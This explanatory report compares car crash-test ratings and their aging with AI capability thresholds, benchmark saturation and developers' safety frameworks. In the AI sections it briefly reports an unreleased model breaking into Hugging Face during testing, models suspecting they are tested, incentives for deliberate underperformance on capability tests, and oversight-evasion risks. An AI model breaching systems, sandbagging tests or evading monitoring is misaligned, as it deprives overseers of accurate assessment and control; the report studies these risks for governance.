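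In 2005, Congress required the price sticker on every new car to show its government safety ratings, and the rule took effect for cars built from September 2007. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP); Safety Labeling* (2011) set the current design. The label shows stars for the car overall and for frontal crashes, side crashes and rollover, with a warning triangle if the tests revealed a safety concern. It also repeats NHTSA's warning about comparing cars of different weights. It doesn't show an expiry date or the version of the criteria.

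Undated stars do little harm while NHTSA keeps the same formula, because stars from different model years remain comparable and an expiry date would remove information that is still correct. They become a problem when the formula changes, as it did for model year 2011.

Honda warned NHTSA that buyers would compare old ratings with new ones because the two labels looked too similar. It suggested showing a single row of stars for each type of crash instead of separate rows for each seat, which would have made a direct comparison impossible. NHTSA answered that buyers could tell the labels apart because only the new one had an overall score.

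But the new label wasn't ready in time for model year 2011, so those cars displayed their new ratings on the old one. A dealer could have parked a 2010 Toyota Camry with five stars for frontal crashes beside a 2011 Camry with three, both with the same label design. The model year would have been the only clue that the scale had changed. NHTSA pointed out that by January 2012, when the new label became compulsory, all the cars at dealers would have ratings under the new system. That was probably right, but it meant that the confusion would end because the older cars had been sold, not because of the new label.

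The same problem as in 2011 could return with the next star ratings. NHTSA now proposes to introduce them together with a new label in late 2029, which would prevent the problem if both arrive on time.

### The Fiat Punto and the Renault Zoe

Euro NCAP sometimes retests old designs that are still on sale. In 2017 the Fiat Punto became the first car to get no stars, and in 2021 the Renault Zoe became the third. The Punto's 2005 scores come from Carbuyer's *Zero-star safety rating for Fiat Punto*, and its 2017 scores come from Hogg (2017), *Fiat Punto is first car to score zero stars in Euro NCAP*. The Zoe's scores come from Autocar's *Renault Zoe given zero stars in Euro NCAP safety tests*.

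| | Fiat Punto | Renault Zoe |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 2005: five stars for adults, three for children, three for pedestrians | 2013: five stars overall |
| Retest | 2017: zero stars | 2021: zero stars |
| Adults | 51% | 43% |
| Children | 43% | 52% |
| Pedestrians and other road users | 52% | 41% |
| Safety technology | 0% | 14% |

The Punto lost its stars almost entirely because of new requirements. Its scores for protecting people would have been enough for at least two stars, according to Euro NCAP's *Fading Stars* (2017). But a car needed a minimum score in every area to get even one star, and the Punto's only standard safety technology, a seat belt reminder for the driver, earned no points. Michiel van Ratingen, then Euro NCAP's secretary general, called the car "well past its best-before date".

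Euro NCAP retested several other facelifted cars at the same time. The Toyota Yaris kept its five stars, which shows that an old design can still earn the top rating, but most of the rest dropped to three, including the Ford C-MAX and the Alfa Romeo Giulietta.

The Zoe is a harder case because both the rules and the car had changed. Renault answered that Euro NCAP had changed its protocol five times since 2013, and that a car with the same equipment can lose up to two stars each time. Taken literally, that allows a loss of ten stars, so it could excuse any result. The Zoe's equipment had also changed, because Renault's update replaced a side airbag that protected the head and chest with one that protected only the chest, according to Euro NCAP's *Renault Laguna’s Legacy Ruined as ZOE and Spring Debase Electric Car Safety* (2021). In the pole test, the driver's head hit the pole.

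Matthew Avery, a Euro NCAP board member, told Autocar that the old airbag might have earned the car one star but no more. If that is right, Renault was largely correct about the stars, since tougher rules account for at least four of the five that the Zoe lost. But the new airbag still gave less protection in a real crash than the old one. Renault said only that it had adapted the car's protective equipment to "real accidentology", which may refer to the airbag. It also listed safety technology that the Zoe offered "according to the equipment level", but the basic rating counts only what every version has. Renault planned to make automatic emergency braking standard from March 2022.

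Retests give buyers much more information than expiry does. If Euro NCAP had let the Punto's old rating lapse, buyers would have seen an unrated car and could have assumed it was still about as good as its five stars for adult protection suggested. But full assessments are too expensive for a program to retest every aging model.

### Old and new rules in the same month

Ratings under old rules can keep appearing after new rules take effect. On 2 September 2026, Euro NCAP announced four results under its 2026 protocols, along with ratings for the Kia K4 and the Mercedes-Benz CLE Cabrio under its 2025 protocols. The Mercedes got five stars under the 2025 protocols, while the Cupra Raval with standard equipment got four under the 2026 ones. A reader who missed the difference would have thought that the two cars had taken the same tests.

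Euro NCAP has practical reasons for this. The CLE Cabrio is a version of a coupé it tested in 2025, and testing a nearly identical car again would be wasteful. ANCAP had already tested the K4 in 2025. Euro NCAP can reuse ANCAP's results if it repeats certain tests, including the offset frontal and side barrier crashes, and publishes no more than one calendar year after ANCAP.

Even ratings of the same car with the same year can differ by region. The iX3 scored 73 percent for Safe Driving in Europe but 71 percent from ANCAP, probably because ANCAP checks speed-limit recognition on local roads. ANCAP also gave the car no points for its steering assistance, even though BMW fits it in Australia and New Zealand. The tests took place in Europe, where the feature isn't standard.

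### Dual ratings

Since 2016, some cars have had two Euro NCAP ratings, a basic one for standard equipment and an optional one that shows how the car performs with an extra safety pack. Euro NCAP has to publish both together, so a carmaker can't announce the better result first.

The gap can be large. In 2017 the Kia Stonic got three stars with standard equipment and five with its pack. In 2026 the Raval and the K4 each gained one star with their packs. The Raval scored 91 percent for Crash Protection with or without the pack, so the pack helps the driver avoid crashes but doesn't change how well the car protects people in one.

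To get the optional rating, the manufacturer must sell the pack as a separate option, and a minimum share of customers must buy it. Without these conditions, a company could earn five stars with equipment that hardly any car has. Euro NCAP checks every year that the optional rating is still valid. It would prefer the Raval's pack to be standard but accepts the option as a compromise that keeps the basic car affordable.

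Dual ratings make the stars harder to use, particularly for secondhand cars. One used Raval can have four stars and another from the same year five, so the buyer has to find out whether the car on offer has the pack. There seems to be no published research on how many buyers realize this.

### What advertisers may say

Euro NCAP (2026) requires carmakers that advertise their ratings to use its official star logo, which includes the year. In its *Publication Guidelines*, Euro NCAP also asks them to submit advertisements for approval in advance. If Euro NCAP suspends a rating because no one has registered the car, the carmaker may not use it for marketing anywhere in the world.

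ANCAP (2014) introduced a similar rule for vehicles rated from July of that year, but some carmakers still left out the date. In September 2018, Hyundai's Australian website said that its updated Tucson SUV had a five-star rating, without mentioning that the rating dated from 2015. By 2018 a car needed automatic emergency braking to be eligible for five stars, and the cheapest Tucson didn't have it. Newton (2018) reported in *Is your car really five-star ANCAP safe?* that other brands also omitted dates. ANCAP had asked Australia's competition regulator for binding rules, but the regulator declined because the law already covered crash safety. Hyundai added the dates within a week of the article.

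In the US, NHTSA's *Government 5-Star Safety Ratings for Motor Vehicles Advertising and Communication Usage Guidelines* mainly restrict exaggeration and contain no general requirement to state the year of the rating criteria. Advertisers may not call a car "safest" or "perfect" based on its stars, add together the stars for different seats, or claim more than five. When they compare frontal or overall ratings, they should compare only cars of the same body style and stay within the weight limit that NHTSA gives buyers. If a carmaker changes a model partway through the year, it should state in its advertisements which cars the revised rating covers. NHTSA can post public warnings about violations on its website, withdraw the ratings in serious cases, and refer deliberate misstatements to the Department of Justice.

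NHTSA used the guidelines against Tesla in October 2018, after Tesla claimed that its Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any vehicle ever tested (Fox Business, *Cease-and-desist*). NHTSA's chief counsel replied that the frontal results and overall scores could not show whether the Model 3 was safer than other five-star cars, and that Tesla had broken the guidelines before (KSL NewsRadio, *Tesla calls Model 3 the safest car ever tested*, 2019).

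NHTSA had a sound technical reason for the rule, because its frontal test doesn't account for differences in weight. But when nearly every car has four or five stars, the rule leaves the maker of an exceptionally safe car with no approved way to say so. Euro NCAP's percentage scores and its awards for the best cars of the year give such a maker something official to advertise.

### What buyers understand

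The best available evidence on date stamps is a 2023 ANCAP survey, in which 48 percent of respondents correctly identified what the date stamp means and 88 percent called the stamp very or quite useful (ANCAP 2024). If both figures cover the same people, at least 40 percent found it useful without knowing what it meant. ANCAP nevertheless concludes that date stamps are "widely used and understood".

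Even 48 percent may be too high. ANCAP's announcement doesn't include the wording of the question or the number of people who answered it. If respondents chose from four answers and those who didn't know guessed at random, only about 31 percent knew the answer (0.31 + 0.69 / 4 ≈ 0.48). The survey also came nine years after ANCAP introduced the date stamp, so buyers had had plenty of time to get used to it.

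People may call information useful in a survey but not use it when they buy. A better test would be to show shoppers the same cars with and without rating dates and compare their choices, but no such experiment seems to have been published. Sales figures can't show whether buyers considered the date. The Renault Zoe, whose five-star rating was then eight years old, was Europe's third-best-selling electric car in the year to October 2021, according to CarSifu's *Renault Zoe goes from hero to zero in Euro NCAP rating*. Its buyers may have overlooked the date, or they may have known it and cared more about the price.

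There is similarly little direct evidence on how much buyers use the stars. Carmakers advertise them and redesign cars to earn them, so they evidently believe stars sell cars. NHTSA meant to study how shoppers read the whole window label, but in 2011 it postponed the research until the fuel economy section was final. For its next label, it planned nine interviews and a survey of 1,000 people, according to PolicyRisk's *Rate Your Car Sticker*. These studies should show whether people understand the new design, but probably not whether it changes which car they choose.

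Company fleets are the buyers most likely to act on the date. ANCAP says that many require five stars and a date stamp no more than six years old. Both programs advise fleets to buy only cars with a date stamp no more than three years old. Once a company adopts such a limit as policy, the date affects every purchase, even if the employees who drive the cars never look at it.

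## How tests for AI capability thresholds lose their meaning

Tests of AI systems can saturate much faster than crash tests. In July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 percent of the problems in a new mathematics test, and 14 months later the best system solved nearly all of them. Saturation is a bigger problem when a company relies on a test to decide whether a system needs extra safeguards, because a test that every new system passes can't show that any of them lacks a dangerous ability.

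### Scores, capability thresholds and compute thresholds

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, and a score is usually the share of them that an AI model (the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT) completes. A score doesn't automatically trigger any action, but people often confuse scores with the two kinds of threshold that companies and lawmakers use.

A *capability threshold* describes something a model could do, or help someone do, and calls for extra safeguards once a model reaches it. Developers set these thresholds themselves, in documents usually called safety frameworks. The nonprofit evaluation group METR compares 12 of them in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and describes the thresholds as levels of ability that would pose severe risks without strong new protections. Here are examples from three leading developers:

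- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.
- OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, as defined in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), covers models that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.
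- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for models that can do all the work of any Google research team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

None of these definitions contains a score, so someone has to judge what the test results imply. Thresholds that sound alike can also differ between companies. Anthropic also has a threshold for automated research, but a model can meet it while costing up to five times as much as the human staff. A model that could do all of the staff's research at three times their cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's.

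A *training-compute threshold* is the number of arithmetic operations in training above which a rule applies to a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and this brings extra duties. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses 10^26. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold.

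Developers can work out how much compute a model will use before training starts, but no one can work out its capabilities that early. However, the amount of compute that went into a model doesn't measure what the model can do. OpenAI keeps its compute and capability thresholds in separate documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with models that the EU AI Act covers, while the company's own capability thresholds don't depend on the legal compute limits.

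### How a test rules out an ability

If a model fails a test of skills that a dangerous task requires, even with good tools and several attempts, it almost certainly can't do the task. If it passes, the developer learns only that the model has those skills. The task may also require skills that the test leaves out, such as practical laboratory work.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability gets a high score on the developer's test 99 percent of the time. How much the developer learns from the test then depends on how often models without the ability also get a high score.

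| Chance that a model without the ability scores high | Chance of the ability after a low score | Chance of the ability after a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 71% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 33% |
| 97% | 7.7% | 20.3% |

In the first row, the test works well. The model will probably score low, and the developer can then almost rule out the ability. In the last row, the test is saturated. The model will almost certainly score high, and the developer's estimate then stays at about 20 percent. The high score shows that the test is too easy to rule out the ability, but it is hardly evidence that the model has the ability.

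Low scores can also mislead if testers don't bring out the model's full ability. If poor testing made capable models score low 20 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, a model with a low score in the first row would have a 5 percent chance of having the ability, almost 20 times the chance at the 1 percent rate. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, but it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind tests conservatively because outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than the company puts into testing for it.

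Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026.

### How fast benchmarks saturate

The research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025 and declared it saturated little more than a year later. The best score at launch was about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that month.

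AI systems still score well below the maximum on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It tests AI systems on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best system scored 2.5 percent at first, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November 2026, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model.

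Odds are better than percentages for comparing progress on the two tests, because percentage scores can't rise much further once they are near 100. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the odds of solving a problem rose from 1:19 to about 41:1, doubling roughly every six weeks. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success rose from 1:39 to about 0.7:1, doubling roughly every 12 weeks. At that rate, the best Remote Labor Index score would pass 90 percent around September 2027. This extrapolates from only two points, but it suggests that a benchmark that was almost impossible at launch may last about two years.

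The two tests together also show that a very high score on one test is weak evidence of other abilities. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed one of the hardest mathematics tests, but it scored only about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index in Anthropic's results, which means it fell short of a professional on about four out of five freelance projects.

Neither benchmark tests for a dangerous ability, but developers have had similar trouble with their own safety tests. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that being confident of this was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Anthropic therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

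A harder test doesn't always solve the problem. To rule out an ability, a test has to be too hard for models that lack the ability but no harder than the dangerous task. The range of suitable difficulty shrinks as models approach the threshold, until no test fits. If a developer can't rule out an ability, its test may be too easy or its model may be very close to the threshold, and the developer can't tell which from a high score alone.

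### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had to decide how to handle such uncertainty in May 2025, before it released Claude Opus 4. Until then it had released all its models under protections called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). The next level, ASL-3, was meant to stop more capable attackers from stealing a model or using it to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

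Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, the company could release a model with ASL-2 protections only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, the model needed ASL-3 protections and a further assessment to confirm that these were enough. Anthropic therefore had to treat a model it was unsure about as if it had crossed the threshold.

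The decision went through several steps:

1. Anthropic concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3 protections, but that models in the near future might.
2. It began to prepare the protections early, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).
3. It tested Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model needed them, as TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* also reported.
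4. It ruled out the need for protections beyond ASL-3.
5. It released the model under ASL-3 and continued testing, with the option of removing the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

The third and fourth steps show that evidence too weak to rule out one threshold can still rule out a higher one.

Anthropic added automatic filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and block a narrow range of material about weapons. It also offered rewards to people who found ways around the filters. To prevent theft of the model, it used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Model files are very large, so the limit gives the company time to notice a theft. For example, copying a 1-terabyte file at 10 megabytes per second would take about 28 hours.

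These protections need extra computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. Whether they are worth using depends on how bad it would be to go without them when they are needed. If that mistake is 50 times as bad as using them when they aren't needed, a developer should use them whenever the chance that they are needed exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. In the invented example above, a low score on the good test brings the chance well below that limit, but a high score on the saturated test leaves it at ten times the limit.

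Caution was relatively easy for Anthropic because the protections were ready and the company could still release its product. It would have been much harder if the next level had required protections that no one knew how to build. Caution also can't keep a threshold useful for long. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse. If every new leading model gets these protections anyway, testing whether a model has reached the threshold no longer affects whether it gets them.

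On May 14, 2025, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the same month it first applied it, by removing the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons threat comes mainly from many people having access to an unprotected model, which is more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft by an employee. This is plausible, but the timing shows how much control a developer has over what its own thresholds require.

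### From "cannot rule out" to "meets the threshold"

OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2026, and its uncertainty lasted only a few weeks. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold.

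If OpenAI had waited for certainty, a model that needed the extra controls would have gone without them for 25 days. This shows that "cannot rule out" can be an early sign of a dangerous capability. It doesn't prove that precaution is usually right, since other models that raise the same doubt may turn out to be harmless.

During testing, a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The new monitoring that OpenAI now requires for training its most capable models takes about 20 percent more computing power, which gives companies a reason to want tests that can still rule out dangerous capabilities.

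### How Anthropic revises its thresholds

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. Its changelog records what changed:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First levels of capability, with safeguards for each |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | No more tests fixed in advance; new threshold for AI research; up to six months between full assessments instead of three |
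| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programs; AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Protection against insiders dropped from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite, with regular risk reports and published safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | More outside review of risk reports |
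| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; fewer employees see the complete risk reports |

Anthropic changed the policy in 2024 because tests go out of date. The original version relied on tests specified in advance. The new version instead required Anthropic to argue, from the best evidence available at the time, that a model was far enough from a threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold itself, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped a fixed safety margin because the science wasn't good enough to determine how large it should be.

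When a company relies on an argument about risk instead of fixed tests, a saturated benchmark no longer forces a wrong decision. But outsiders can't check an argument as easily as a score, and the company can choose its evidence after seeing the results. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that one actor's view of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It thinks outside bodies should ultimately judge such arguments.

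The threshold for AI research shows how hard it is to define an ability precisely. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, or if AI's contribution to research doubles the rate of AI progress. In the first version of this definition, "doubling" could also have meant that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant twice as much progress. If models normally improved by a factor of 9 in a year, they would have to improve by a factor of 81 that year, the usual progress of two years.

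In July, Anthropic added that the threshold isn't crossed if progress stays constant or slows down, even if it would have been much slower without AI. For example, if AI tools double the pace of research while a chip shortage halves it, progress continues at the old rate and the model stays below the threshold. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but a model could do much of Anthropic's research without crossing it. The company has a separate threshold for models that could sabotage important work like this. It admits that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

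Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, the company had originally committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. It commits to delays for its most capable models if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all relevant competitors have strong protections that it has yet to match. The policy doesn't require a delay if a competitor with weak protections is close behind, although Anthropic says it remains free to pause.

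Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The argument has some force, since one company's pause doesn't remove the risk from the others. But several companies could make the same argument at once, each citing the others, and then none of them would stop at a threshold.

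Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind revise theirs

The two other companies have published fewer versions. Google DeepMind lists the dates of its four, and the table adds OpenAI's two.

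| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first version | December 2023 | Four levels of risk, from low to critical |
| OpenAI, version 2 | April 15, 2025 | Only two levels, High and Critical; persuasion no longer covered |
| Google DeepMind, 1.0 | May 17, 2024 | First "critical capability levels" |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 | February 4, 2025 | Recommended security for each level; an approach to deceptive models |
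| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | New threshold for harmful manipulation; sharper definitions |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | Lower "tracked capability levels"; stronger recommended security |

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut its capability scale from four levels to two, High and Critical. When OpenAI announced the change, it explained that a High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, while a Critical model could create entirely new ones. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. The two lower levels had no such requirements, so removing them changed little in practice. However, the scale now mostly shows when a model has reached a threshold, whereas the lower levels could also show it getting close.

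Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its rules depend on competitors. It had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk", but Fortune (2025) reported that it might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Safety experts disagreed about the revision, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in at Hugging Face and the early results for Astra as signs of growing risk. Constantin reports that OpenAI thinks the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a finished replacement yet.

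Google DeepMind has a more explicit way to deal with tests that become too easy. It sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level. A model that reaches the alert threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so the company examines it more closely. If the company finds that the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold. It may also adjust the threshold or test more often if AI progresses so fast that the safety margin becomes too small.

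Suppose the alert is set at a score of 60 percent on a test of biological knowledge. A new model scores 70, but experts find that it still can't guide a beginner through the practical work. Raising the alert to 80 would be reasonable, because the test was too easy. But a rule that allows this change would also let a company raise an alert simply because it was inconvenient. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to see evidence other than the score, such as the experts' findings.

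Since April 2026, Google DeepMind has also used "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. A model reaches one of these levels if its ability to evade oversight means that the company "cannot rule out" a significant loss of human control. The framework is meant to address risks in proportion to their severity (Google DeepMind, 2025), so these levels call for lighter measures than the critical ones. The company reviews the framework at least once a year.

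Google DeepMind also considers rivals' models. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk. A threshold in any of these three frameworks can therefore restrict a developer less when competitors' models cross it, even if its definition and tests stay the same.

All 12 frameworks in METR's comparison included rules for updates, but only eight set conditions for halting development plans. METR compared older versions, so these numbers may have changed.

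### How laws revise compute thresholds

A compute threshold can stop tracking the abilities it stands for, even though it can't saturate as a test does, because more efficient training lets developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. In an example Anthropic uses to illustrate a different point, computing power and efficiency each grow threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^25 operations would need only about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later, and would fall below the European threshold. Meanwhile, a developer that started at 10^24 operations would pass the threshold in about two years by using more computing power.

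These trends call for opposite corrections. Lowering the limit would cover small but efficient models, while raising it would exempt the growing number of models that no longer stand out, so no single limit can do both.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example if algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time.

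The Commission can also designate a model below the compute limit as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent, and a developer above the limit can argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk. Capability tests may therefore matter even under a law based on compute, but a saturated test would do little to help a developer prove that its model poses no such risk.

California's Department of Technology must assess each year whether SB 53's definitions, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, need updating. Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The department can't change the threshold itself, so the legislature would have to amend the law, and an amendment passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028.

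SB 53 also requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, to publish the new version with their reasons. But developers still decide where to set the capability thresholds in those frameworks.

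## Which practices carry over from car ratings to AI thresholds

Raising a threshold has opposite effects for cars and for AI. When Euro NCAP raises its minimum score for five stars from 70 points to 80, fewer cars qualify and carmakers have to do more. If the EU raised its training-compute threshold from 10^25 operations to 10^26, the extra duties would apply to fewer models and developers could do less.

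### Which direction is stricter

| Change | Car rating | AI capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the cut-off score | Stricter: fewer cars get five stars | Looser: fewer models need safeguards |
| Make the test harder, keep the cut-off | Stricter: fewer cars get five stars | Looser: fewer models need safeguards |
| Add a test for another danger | Stricter: one more way to lose a star | Stricter: one more way to need safeguards |
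| Change nothing while products improve | Nearly every car gets five stars | Nearly every new model needs safeguards |

The reversal also changes who wants an update. Carmakers gain from delay, and in 2025 they asked NHTSA for it. AI developers gain from a rise in the level at which their duties begin, so they have reason to want that quickly. The slow public consultation that has delayed updates to the American star ratings could therefore be useful for AI, provided it applies only to changes that loosen a threshold. Changes that tighten one should be able to take effect at once.

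As with car safety stars, a higher standard for AI safeguards is a stricter one. For example, a higher security standard requires a developer to protect a model against more capable thieves.

### Published comparisons with crash tests

Nobody seems to have published a practice-by-practice comparison of car ratings and AI capability thresholds, though several authors have compared crash tests with AI safety tests more generally. Most of the AI counterparts described here are therefore inferences from how the car programs work.

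*Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons* (Sinha and Croak, 2023) gave a car's five-star rating as an example of a safety benchmark and announced Google's support for an AI equivalent. MLCommons, a nonprofit engineering consortium, released that equivalent, AILuminate, in December 2024. According to the WIRED article *A New Benchmark for the Risks of AI*, MLCommons wanted it to work like car safety ratings, where developers would compete for good grades and the standard would then improve. AILuminate grades how well a chatbot resists harmful requests, so a harder test sets a stricter standard, as with cars.

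Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, says it modeled its Youth AI Safety Institute on independent crash-test ratings. Hajdari (2026), in *Margrethe Vestager backs new AI Safety Institute for children*, questioned whether anyone can crash-test products that change continuously and behave differently in different contexts. The institute's funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, which creates a conflict of interest much like carmakers paying for their own tests. The institute still rated OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk" in October 2026.

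Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about the comparison in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. They point out that the idea of car safety first centered on driver error, then on the car's design, and later expanded to include pedestrians. They want AI tests to develop the same way, and want developers' pre-release tests to be corrected with evidence from real use.

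In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) reject the comparison between crash tests and AI tests. A car that withstands a crash at 100 kilometers per hour should also withstand a slower one, because engineers understand the forces involved. No comparable theory predicts how an AI model will behave outside its test. To show this, Stanovsky and colleagues gave 11 models 160 dangerous requests, with each request written in 20 versions that differed only in wording or formatting. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percent between versions, and for one by as much as 20 percent. Some models refused a request in one version and answered it in another.

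Stanovsky and colleagues are right that cars differ from AI models here, but they make crash tests sound more general than they are. Engineers can use physics to extrapolate from a fast crash to a slow one of the same kind, but buyers couldn't tell from an SUV's good driver-side rating that its passenger side would fold up. Sensitivity to wording also matters less for capability thresholds than for refusals. If a model completes a dangerous task under any wording of the request, it has the ability, so testers can try many wordings and count the best result. They can still miss an ability that someone else later brings out.

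### A fixed revision schedule

Euro NCAP's three-year cycle lets carmakers plan and keeps revisions from slipping for years, as revisions to the American ratings have. An AI developer or regulator could likewise publish a date for reviewing each threshold and its tests. SB 53 and some developers' frameworks already require a review at least once a year.

Euro NCAP's three-year cycle would be much too long for AI thresholds. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark meant to be hard for AI, leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the gap between slow standards and fast-changing AI a "temporal mismatch". If each test lasted 14 months, as FrontierMath Tier 4 did, developers would use up about two and a half tests in one Euro NCAP cycle.

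Another option is to start a revision when scores reach a set level. Suppose a new test takes six months to build, and the old one stops being useful once the best model scores 90 percent (odds of 9:1). On FrontierMath Tier 4, the odds of solving a problem doubled about every six weeks. At that rate they would grow about twentyfold in six months, so work on the next test would have to begin when the best score reached 31 percent (odds of 0.45:1). On the Remote Labor Index, where the odds doubled every 12 weeks, work could wait until the best score reached 67 percent. A yearly review would still be a useful backup in case progress suddenly speeds up or nobody acts on the scores.

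### Steps announced in advance

Steps announced in advance, such as Euro NCAP's soft landing, give carmakers time to redesign their cars. AI developers similarly need time to build safeguards. A regulator could announce that models above a threshold must be secure against criminals now and against foreign intelligence services in two years.

Giving developers lead time works only for strengthening safeguards that already exist. A car that misses next year's limit is no more dangerous than it was this year, but a model can gain a dangerous ability before its safeguards are due. OpenAI took 25 days to go from doubting whether Astra was below its cybersecurity threshold to confirming that it wasn't. That is shorter than any lead time carmakers would consider fair.

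Announcing that a capability threshold will rise would give an AI developer an incentive to hold back a model for a few months and then release it without safeguards it would have needed earlier. Carmakers have the opposite incentive when rating rules are about to get tougher, and some seem to have had their cars tested early to avoid the new rules.

Advance notice also has to leave out the test questions. A developer that knows them can train its model on the answers, whereas a carmaker that knows every detail of a crash test still has to build a stronger car, at least in the part that the test hits. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to prevent this. MLCommons prepared 24,000 prompts, gave developers half of them for practice and kept the other half secret for grading. It also holds prompts in reserve so that it can replace some of the secret ones and check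 whether models have merely learned the test.

That protects tests of safe behavior. Capability tests instead create an incentive to score low, so secrecy has to keep developers and models from recognizing the test and deliberately underperforming.

### Dated and expiring results

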